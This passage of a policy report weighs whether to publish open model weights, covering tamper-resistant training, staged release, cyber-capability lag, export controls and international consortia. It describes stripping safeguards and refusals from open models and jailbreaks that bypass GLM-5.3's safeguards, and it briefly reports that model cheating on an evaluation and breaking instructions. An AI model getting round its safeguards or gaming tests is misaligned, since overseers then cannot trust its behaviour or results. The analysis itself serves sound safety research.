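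Independent tests of earlier methods are less encouraging. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five with special defenses. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack, but counted it only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model ended above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

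TAR reduced the worst result for a model with 8 billion weights from 0.88 to 0.76. But the model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Few people would choose such a model, and those who wanted to misuse it could download a different one. Two other defenses pushed scores on the general test below 0.1, about what guessing would achieve, and the models still became harmful. In a smaller trial, ordinary models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-weight relatives.

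Some defenses did better against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. Booster, a defense they tuned against this attack, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such a defense could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful.

Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures. Each of the fifteen defenses they examined assumed a limited attacker, such as one who makes a small change or trains for a short time. An attacker who keeps going eventually exceeds the limits the defense was built for. When the team ran its own longer tests, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on the same scale, though one defense kept it low throughout on one of the four models.

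### Models that lose their abilities when retrained for harm

A self-degrading model is designed to become useless if someone retrains it for harm. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces a method called SEAM for building such models.

Each step of training moves the weights in a direction that reduces the model's error on the training examples. SEAM adjusts the model so that the direction for harmful examples is closer to the opposite of the direction for ordinary tasks. Training the model to give better harmful answers then makes it worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also makes the model worse at harmful answers from the start, so an attacker needs more training steps to reach a given level of harm, and each step further damages the model's general abilities.

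Adding SEAM to a model with 7 billion weights lowered its average score on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8. After 250 steps of the most aggressive harmful retraining, the score fell below 30, close to guessing on some of the tests. Legitimate fine-tuning still worked, with the protected model reaching 17.3% on school math problems, compared with 18.8% for the unprotected one. Training on 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions did not trigger the collapse, which matters to people who work on subjects such as crime or drug abuse.

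An attacker might try to preserve the model's abilities by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the protected model kept its abilities, but its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model.

This is a much better trade-off than TAR's, but the evidence comes from SEAM's developers, and 250 steps is a short attack. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% while its general score is above 30. In one test, they prepared SEAM with some categories of harm and attacked it with others. After the mildest attack, the model scored 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7 for general ability, so it was compromised by their own definition. They leave to later research whether SEAM works on very large models and whether it survives attacks designed to get around it.

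A related method, SDD, has done poorly in outside tests. It trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this training will damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues found that SDD changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on two of the models they tested.

### Weights that run only in a protected environment

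A developer could also distribute weights that people can use only under certain conditions. There are several ways to do this:

- The developer encrypts the weights, and only approved chips can unlock and run them.
- The weights stay encrypted even while the model is running, and users need the developer's help to prepare each request.
- Users get most of the model, but the developer keeps a few of its layers on a server.

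None of these methods changes the knowledge stored in the model, so in principle they need not make its answers worse. Their drawbacks are lower speed, extra equipment and less independence. For example, a split model has to contact the developer's server for every token it generates. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, this would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer.

Casper and colleagues report that existing systems for computing on encrypted weights can handle models with only tens of millions of weights. Locking a model to particular chips could work for larger models, but it needs specialized hardware that many users don't have. The host of the machine may also be the attacker, as with the locks proposed for a consortium. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated these approaches at frontier scale. Splitting a model may also be unsafe, because attackers can easily reconstruct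 the missing part when it is small.

These methods also remove much of the appeal of open weights. A hospital that needs the developer's key or server can lose its model in a political dispute, as Fable 5's customers did. Casper and colleagues therefore don't regard such releases as open in the usual sense. The methods could be useful for a trial period before full publication, when the developer wants to be able to withdraw the model.

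### Safety tools shipped alongside the model

Developers can publish separate safety tools alongside the weights. The most common is a classifier that checks each request before the main model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has released one called Qwen3Guard.

These tools suit honest deployers, such as a school that wants to offer its pupils a chatbot. Fine-tuning the main model can weaken the model's own refusals, but it doesn't weaken the classifier, which is separate. The deployer can also adjust the classifier, for instance to let a security team discuss malicious code that a public chatbot should block.

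A hostile user can leave the classifier out, so a developer should ignore such tools when estimating what attackers could do with the weights. The developer can still count them when estimating how often ordinary products will cause harm by accident.

### Combining these methods with filtered data

It makes sense to use both filtering and refusal training, because filtering limits a model's knowledge and refusal training limits which requests it answers. If someone removes the refusals, the model will answer questions on the filtered subject but still lack knowledge of it. Circuit breaking largely stopped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model from using documents supplied at run time, but adding it helps only against people who don't retrain the model.

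A developer has to test safeguards in combination, because their resistance may not add up. If removing the refusals takes 500 training steps and teaching the model the missing subject takes 10,000, the total may still be 10,000, because the same training could do both.

Tse and colleagues describe a newer approach that combines the two stages. During the original training, the developer confines selected abilities to separate modules, then leaves those modules out of the public release. An approved laboratory could receive the complete model, while everyone else would get one without the dangerous abilities. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, but it would avoid training two large models.

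For now, "built-in safety" makes misuse harder, but how much harder varies greatly with what the developer is trying to protect. An attacker can remove refusals from a small model with perhaps a few dollars and an afternoon's work. Restoring missing scientific knowledge is harder, because the attacker has to find good material and recognize whether the retrained model is right. That might stop an amateur working alone, but probably not a well-funded laboratory.

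Tamper-resistant training, as Tse and colleagues describe it, aims to make removing a safeguard nearly as hard as training the model again. For a frontier model, that would stop almost everyone from removing the safeguard, but no published method comes close. Until one does, a developer that advertises built-in safety should state how much money, data and skill its testers needed to defeat it.

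## Deciding whether to publish the weights

No safeguard published so far can reliably stop a skilled attacker who has a capable model's weights. A developer that wants to publish therefore has to accept some misuse, and decide whether the benefits are worth the harm and whether people could get most of those benefits more safely. Governments face the same questions on behalf of everyone the model could harm, including people who never use it.

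### What publication gives and what it removes

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to use than closed ones, which saves money both for companies testing their own defenses and for criminals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the price of one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network. At the developers' list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. V4-Pro didn't get as far, however.

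People who run a model themselves can also keep their data private and adapt the model to local needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone that works without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. None of these projects needs the world's most capable model.

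| Benefit | Does it require publishing the newest model? | Could a closed model provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | No, since older models are often good enough | Partly, if the developer cuts its prices |
| Privacy | Only for work that weaker models can't do | Partly, through contracts that the customer has to trust |
| Local adaptation | Rarely | Partly, through fine-tuning on the developer's computers |
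| Outside research | Sometimes, because findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones | Yes, if the developer gives researchers enough access |
| Less concentrated power | Yes, because an outdated model is weak competition | No |

Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that described a gradient of access, considers the last benefit the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review.

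In exchange for these benefits, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor, correct or withdraw the model. This matters little for a model that identifies plant diseases, but a great deal for one that can break into a hospital's network. Most of the benefits come from models well behind the frontier, while the newest models create most of the new danger. A developer can therefore often preserve much of the benefit by publishing its best model later or publishing a different one.

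### How much time the lag gives defenders

If open models trail closed ones by some months, people who defend computer systems have that long to prepare. They can use the best closed model to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that could be used to exploit them.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. It gave models 70 short tasks and matched each open model with a closed one that did about equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the longer attacks because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the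 true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete, a measure that isn't limited to hacking.

AISI warned that its estimate might not apply to the next generation of models, because two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had improved unusually fast. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag between closed and open-weight models did not grow in this case, though one case can't establish a trend.

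A well-run software company can protect many of its customers in a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But each fix still has to reach the people who use the software. Suppose a company takes two months to find and fix the flaws, and a third of the customers who are still exposed install the fix in each later month. If an open model as capable as Mythos Preview appears four months after the company starts, 44% of customers are still exposed, compared with 13% if it appears after seven months.

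These figures are illustrative and assume that the company had the closed model from the first day. A small software project that wasn't invited gets no window. Hospitals and factories also run machines that they can't update quickly, or at all. Publishing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The work starts again with each new set of models, so defenders who need nine months for each generation will fall further behind.

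The argument is even weaker for biology. A software update can't protect people from a new virus, and stockpiling masks or developing a vaccine may take longer than the window. AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

The lag also depends on what developers decide. A developer that publishes the most capable open model yet cuts short the time defenders have to prepare, whereas releasing a model that trails other open ones barely affects the lag. The developer of the leading open model therefore has the most reason to ask, before publishing, whether defenders are ready.

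### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, Axios reported. After two weeks of tests with selected security partners, Z.ai published the weights under a license with few restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published an analysis on September 29 comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never released to the public. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results.

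| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could be chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, so GLM-5.3 could do something that its predecessor could not. In another trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

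GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

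Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so other evidence is needed, and there is a fair amount. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI used it to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks and, in a separate evaluation, break its instructions. The model's ability is well established, but how much harm it has caused is much less clear.

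Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the United States to develop more open models. *Media Monitor* presents this as a dispute between Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favors more caution. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed an open letter defending open-weight AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

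Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that if a few AI companies come to dominate, they can design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. Jensen Huang had resigned by mid-November, and Lambert expects much of the company's funding for open models to end.

Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that there was little sign of disaster more than a month after its release. Researchers then disclosed many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous and doubts that "fine" was the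 right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry changes how it works with software.

He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step. An attacker who can exploit Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious website. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage. But the lack of public evidence of harm is less reassuring than he first suggested, because nobody keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded weights. If criminals used GLM-5.3 in a break-in, investigators might never know. A large number of vulnerability disclosures doesn't prove that open models caused harm either, since defenders also disclose flaws they find.

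Both sides could at least accept that GLM-5.3 gave anyone with enough computing power an ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders, and that two weeks of testing with partners gave most software users too little time to prepare.

### Steps between closed and open

A developer that isn't ready to publish has several other choices, and *Media Monitor* reports that many experts favor staged release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes its own models, suggests asking whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The developer would then pick the most open option that the evidence supports and repeat the assessment as defenses improve.

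**Delay** is the simplest choice. Z.ai's two-week delay set a useful precedent. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release on safety grounds. But two weeks may be too short, since security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and GLM-5.3 could find many flaws at once. Instead of setting a fixed date, a developer could wait until, for example, the makers of the main browsers and operating systems have fixed the serious flaws that the model found. It would still need to set a latest date for publication, or one slow company could block it forever.

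**Release to vetted users** gives defenders time to search for flaws while others wait, as it did for Anthropic's partners. But the developer chooses the defenders, and a company in California or Beijing may overlook a hospital network in Kenya. National cybersecurity agencies could nominate users, which would spread access more fairly and give the developer less control over who gets it.

**Access in tiers** extends this to everyone. The public might use the model through a filtered API, verified security teams might get fewer restrictions, and selected research institutes might get the weights. Z.ai restricted access temporarily, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement. Temporary tiers suit dangers that defenders can fix. If the danger is a biological weapon, the weights may never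 be safe to publish.

**A smaller or filtered version** lets the developer publish something immediately. In October 2026 Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of a separate model, Muse Spark Open. According to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), the open model can run on two Mac Studio desktops and will satisfy many customers who might have paid Meta for the closed one. A smaller model usually has weaker dangerous abilities, but more people can afford to run it, including more who would misuse it. The developer should therefore test the smaller model separately instead of assuming it is safe.

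These choices work well together. A developer might publish a filtered version immediately and offer the full model through an API, then publish the full weights when defenders have caught up. It would lose some sales and some goodwill among open-source programmers, but it could change its mind at any stage before publishing the full weights.

### What export controls and bans can reach

Developers can ignore voluntary stages, so governments may want to impose them by law. Export controls are one tool, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table lists the main places where a government could act.

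| Where the rule applies | What a government could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Restrict sales to foreign developers | Chips that the other country makes or already has |
| Weights before publication | Require tests, a delay or a license | Developers in other countries |
| Websites that share models | Order them to remove a model | Private copies and foreign websites |
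| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run a listed model | Private computers and foreign clouds |
| Users | Make it illegal to run the model | Anyone already willing to break the law |

Restricting American models does little to limit Chinese ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the US government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had reportedly trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

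Chip controls may encourage companies to publish weights. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese startups have too few chips to train new models and also serve all their users. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the models. Chip controls could still slow the training of dangerous models, but a government shouldn't assume that they also reduce the number of open models.

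A complete ban on open weights would need rules for most rows of the table, and a way to decide which models it covers. Banning every model would affect the cassava diagnosis as well as GLM-5.3, while banning only dangerous ones would require someone to test each model before release. Stopping a few well-known domestic companies from publishing would be fairly easy, because training a frontier model takes a lot of money and equipment. Keeping a foreign model off private computers would be close to impossible, and criminals would keep their copies even if honest companies deleted theirs. An American ban would probably also face a free-speech challenge, since a US appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

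A narrower law could require tests and a minimum delay only for the few models that come close to a developer's or regulator's red lines. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. That default is sensible for most models, but for those that might help someone cause a pandemic, a restriction that waited for proof of harm would come too late, because nobody can recall published weights.

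### American, European and Chinese policy in late 2026

The United States has not banned open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. Pressure for a ban may return. Lawfare repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for one every three to five months.

American policy also has conflicting aims. The Department of Energy promotes open models for science through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. But the administration has expressed concern about Chinese open models, and in August it was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese AI camps, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Choosing the American camp would be expensive for countries that rely on free Chinese weights.

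The European Union permits open weights but regulates the strongest models. Its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about half as many as GPT-4's. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling published weights could stop official downloads and new European products, but it would not remove existing copies. The law is therefore most useful before publication, when the prospect of losing European customers can still influence a developer's decision to release the weights.

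In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" and for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster reads this as a tension the Chinese government has not resolved. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought China prestige, foreign users and possible customers for its cloud companies, and they undercut expensive American models.

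Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because China already monitors its internet closely and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. If he is right, the policy could change quickly after one bad incident, and countries that rely on new Chinese weights should plan for that.

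### Does one unfiltered rival cancel the benefit?

If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from its model but a competitor publishes an equally capable model without doing so, an attacker will download the competitor's model. The first developer will have made its own model less useful to vaccine researchers or security teams without protecting anyone.

This objection is serious because there are many competitors. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. Something close to the problem has already happened. After Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model scored lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's hacking test, so an attacker who cared only about that score would have chosen DeepSeek's model.

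Suppose seven developers reach the same level, and each has an independent 80% chance of filtering its model. The chance that all seven do so is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. One developer's decision determines whether an unfiltered model exists only if the other six all filter theirs, and the chance of that is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The benefit of filtering is therefore much smaller than a developer might hope, but it isn't zero. If each developer's chance of filtering rose to 95%, the chance that all seven filtered would be about 70%.

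It helps that the developers' choices aren't really independent. All seven Chinese developers answer to one government, so a single rule from Beijing could require them all to filter. Companies also copy methods that work. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the United States develop better safeguards for open models and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That would work best for safeguards that cost developers little.

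For this reason, the objection is weaker for biology than for hacking. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, and few customers choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous viruses, so nearly all developers might agree to do it. Hacking ability is closely tied to programming ability, which customers pay for, so a developer that removes hacking ability risks losing business to one that doesn't.

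A rival's unfiltered model cancels the benefit of filtering only from the day it appears. If the filtered model comes out three months earlier, defenders get those three months. The first developer to reach a new level of ability can't excuse an unfiltered release by pointing to rivals, because no rival has yet published anything as dangerous. A later developer has a better excuse, but it should check that the rival's model is as capable as its own after both have had the same further training.

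A filtered model is still less likely to help someone who never looks for an alternative, such as a teenager using whatever chatbot a website offers. Ordinary refusals provide much of this benefit at a lower cost.

### Does restricting open models make people less safe?

Some supporters of open weights go further and argue that restrictions increase the danger, for example because attackers will get capable models anyway and only defenders will obey the rules. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the claim that restrictions can hurt victims, since the defenders needed an open model because closed ones refused to help.

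But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which was already public and can stay available even if a much stronger successor is delayed. A delay harms defenders only if they can't use the stronger model in the meantime, so it makes sense to give them early access through vetted release.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the June order against Anthropic restricted an American model but left the same abilities available elsewhere, where America could not see how people were using them. That is a good argument against driving users from a monitored closed model to an unmonitored open one, but it hardly supports publishing more weights, since nobody can monitor how people use those either.

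Supporters also compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose users find and fix each other's bugs. Researchers do learn a great deal from open weights, and AISI's own Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its work. But the comparison fails on repairs, because a programmer can read a faulty line of Linux and replace it, while nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights in the same way. Someone who wants a dangerous model also won't switch to a repaired version.

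Hedlin worries that if the United States gave up on open models, countries that want cheap, adaptable AI would use Chinese models, and Washington would have little influence over their safeguards. He adds that an American proposal to limit open models would look like an attempt to cripple Chinese companies if America had no comparable models. His main proposal is that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

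The reasoning about influence is persuasive, but a prize that large could backfire. It would speed up the development of open models in general, and if the safety standard were weak, the government would be paying to shorten the time defenders have to prepare. The government should pay only for models that stay below a dangerous level after experts have tried to make them harmful. It could also reward developers for models that are as capable as existing open models but have better safeguards, without requiring them to surpass the most capable ones.

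The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions can concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. A six-month delay is useful only if people use it to make those repairs, so a government that imposes one should also pay for them, especially for hospitals, water companies and small software projects that can't afford them.

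A general ban on publishing weights would undermine safety, because honest users would lose the models while determined attackers kept their copies. That objection is much less convincing against a temporary delay for the most dangerous models, provided that defenders and independent researchers can use them in the meantime.

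## When an international project publishes open models

A group of countries can train a model together, build safeguards into its weights and let anyone download it. Airbus for AI and Project Tapestry come close to this, and Switzerland has already published a model built by public institutions. The two international projects give much more detail on how members would share the work than on how they would decide whether a model is safe to release.

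### Airbus for AI

European governments created Airbus because none of their national aircraft makers could compete with Boeing alone. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea do the same for AI by founding a joint "Public AI Company".

Each country would take part through at least one organization, such as a company (Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada) or a public laboratory (RIKEN in Japan). The organizations would pool compute and experts, sell access through a single API, and jointly carry out pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text. Each would then adapt the shared model to local languages and culture, run it in local data centers and own the adapted version. Tan and colleagues compare these organizations to national airlines, which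 own and fly the planes that Airbus builds.

The project described in Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) would start with ten people working for three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours, worth around $150,000. That is enough computing time to run 46 chips throughout, and a thousandth of what the European Future AI Initiative has been promised each year. The team would build a first product on existing open models instead of training a $2 billion model of its own. In September 2025, the paper described the idea as still in incubation.

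Tan and colleagues want open-source programmers as allies but don't firmly promise to publish the company's weights. Their safety measures appear only in an optional arrangement, under which a country would regulate its national organization like an electricity company. Independent auditors, funded by a small charge on revenue, would check for bias, unreliability and the risk of misuse. Regulators might also let the organization earn a return on new investments only if it published weights or accepted an audit. The "or" is a mistake, because the organization could meet the condition by publishing an unaudited model.

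Each country would decide whether to adopt this arrangement, so the shared model might have no auditor. The proposal also needs a list of dangerous abilities to test for and someone with the authority to stop a release.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026. The project's members so far include the publicly funded Indian AI developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York and two technology companies. The AI Alliance calls the project a consortium, although no group of governments oversees it.

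Members want to train a model together without handing over their data, which may be confidential or subject to national law. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a repeating cycle:

1. The project sends a shared base model to every participating site.
2. Each site trains the model further on its own data, which stays there.
3. The site sends back the changes in the weights.
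4. Reviewers decide which changes to accept and combine them into a new base. They keep a history so that they can reverse a particular change later.
5. The project sends out the new base.

In the simplest version, if the base has weights w and n sites send back changes d₁ to dₙ, the new weights are the old ones plus the average change:

w + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Every partner may also turn the base into a national or specialized model that it fully owns.

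In its first results, reported on September 1, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). With the same total amount of training, combining the sites' changes half as often made the result about a third worse. Unequal equipment also caused trouble. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and picked up only a couple of its partner's updates.

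These were small experiments. The project plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one from summer 2027, if it has enough compute, data and money. In the meantime, it intends to build on another developer's open-weight model. It has some initial sponsors, but its roadmap doesn't include a budget.

Several provisional working groups are responsible for safety. The AI Alliance wants one to define the evidence needed to accept a claim that a model is safe, and another to make sure that safeguards remain intact when changes are combined. Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* also lists "release gates" among the first group's duties. The descriptions do not name any dangerous abilities, or specify what score would stop a release or how hard testers should try to undo the safeguards.

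Keeping data at each site also makes filtering harder to enforce. Reviewers receive changes to billions of model weights and cannot read the documents that produced them. If one laboratory trained on dangerous virology papers, it could put back knowledge that every other member had left out. The members could run the same filter at every site, let auditors inspect the results and test the combined model before publishing it. But filtering can't remove knowledge already in a base model that the project adopts, so it would protect best in a model that the project trained from scratch.

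Being able to reverse a change is useful mainly before a model is published. Even then, the reversal may be incomplete, because later training will have built on the bad change.

Another early result gives reason for caution about leaving safety training to each member. Training a model on material from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. Safety training could fail in the same way, producing a model that answers a questionnaire correctly but still helps with a dangerous task. Testers should therefore give each national version realistic tasks as well as questions.

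### Apertus, a public model that already exists

Apertus is a national project, but it shows what public institutions can build and publish. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the project's first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, led the work with Switzerland's national supercomputing center. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team published its code, earlier versions of the models and the scripts for preparing the data, so outsiders can examine almost every step.

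The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a third of GPT-4's total and below the threshold of 10²⁵ above which European law presumes systemic risk.

The team removed toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them from the training data. It also used a training method that skips some tokens when calculating the model's error, which makes it hard for the model to memorize documents word for word. These measures protect authors and privacy, but they aren't designed to keep weapons knowledge out of the model. Before release, the team ran standard safety tests and tried harmful requests by hand, and found nothing it thought justified a delay. It warned users to adapt and test the models further before deploying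 them.

The next version has a better procedure, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). For each release candidate, the team makes a copy with refusals removed, tests what that copy can do and gives outside evaluators access to it. People must also examine every candidate by hand before it is released.

This is more concrete than anything in the two international plans, and a consortium could adopt it immediately. But removing refusals reveals only what a model already knows, not what an attacker could add with further training, which OpenAI tried to measure with gpt-oss. The Apertus team also measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP, the collection of tests used in the Deep Ignorance experiment, but does not try to lower the score because that knowledge overlaps with general ability. That is reasonable for a fairly small model, but a consortium near the frontier would need to train test copies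 of its model to be harmful and consider filtering its training data.

### Exclusivity and publication

An exclusive project depends on outsiders lacking its abilities, and publishing its best weights would give them those abilities. It would also undermine the project's limit on outside training runs, which Forethought's plan sets at 10²⁷ operations. If the project published a model trained with ten times as many, a country could download the product of a training run it was forbidden to carry out, then fine-tune it while staying far below the limit. The project would also lose leverage, because it can cut off a country's API access for breaking the rules but can't take back a download.

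A project that is trying to catch up loses less by publishing its weights. The leading developers would learn little from them, and free copies might attract users who would never have paid for its API. But the danger to the public doesn't depend on whether the project is ahead or behind. A model can trail the best closed models and still be the most capable one that anybody can download, as GLM-5.3 was for hacking.

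Publishing the models also gives countries less reason to pay for membership. Project Tapestry offers its contributors improved base models and the right to adapt them, but anyone can get both if those models are public. Members would still get earlier access, a say in the training data and help with their own languages. A consortium that plans to publish should make those benefits large enough to be worth the fee.

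Forethought handles the conflict through its voting rules, which treat publishing weights as a major decision that any four of the nine founders could block. That is a sensible default, but it does not require a model to pass any test first, and six governments could agree to publish a dangerous model because it was popular or because they needed a success. The founders should vote only on models that have met limits set before training.

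Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint for bridge powers leaves the choice among licensing, central access and publication to the founders. This makes it easier to recruit governments with different aims, but postpones the argument until after they have spent the money. A country that joined to gain an advantage over its competitors and one that joined to create a public good could both feel cheated. Before paying, the founders should at least agree on which model abilities would rule out publication.

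### An illustrative case with three models

Suppose twelve countries, each with one vote, run a partnership that has a small model, a filtered model and a frontier system. The figures in this example are invented.

Before training, the members choose a test of how much a model helps someone produce a biological weapon. They set the danger limit at a score of 30% and test each model after experts have spent $2 million and three months trying to make it as harmful as possible. Because attacks will improve after release, they leave a margin of 12 points and publish only models that score below 18%. They also compare each model's hacking ability with that of the best open-weight model already available.

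| | Small general model | Filtered model | Most capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Runs on a laptop | Eight months behind the frontier; never trained on dangerous virology | At the frontier; unfiltered |
| Biology score after the experts' attack | 7% | 15% | 52% |
| Hacking ability | Far below the best open model | Slightly below the best open model | Far above the best open model |
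| Vote | Simple majority to publish | Eight of the twelve members to publish | Eight of the twelve to open an API; no vote can publish the weights |
| Access | Published weights | Approved laboratories and security teams for three months, then published weights | API for vetted users |
| Plan for failure | Warn users and publish a corrected version | Warn DNA suppliers and software companies, ask websites to remove copies and pay for emergency defenses | Suspend the API and move essential services to the filtered model |

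The small model passes easily, but its size alone doesn't make it safe. Developers often improve small models by training them on a stronger model's answers. If the members had used the frontier system's answers without filtering them, the small model might have learned enough biology to score 20%, in which case its weights would have to stay private.

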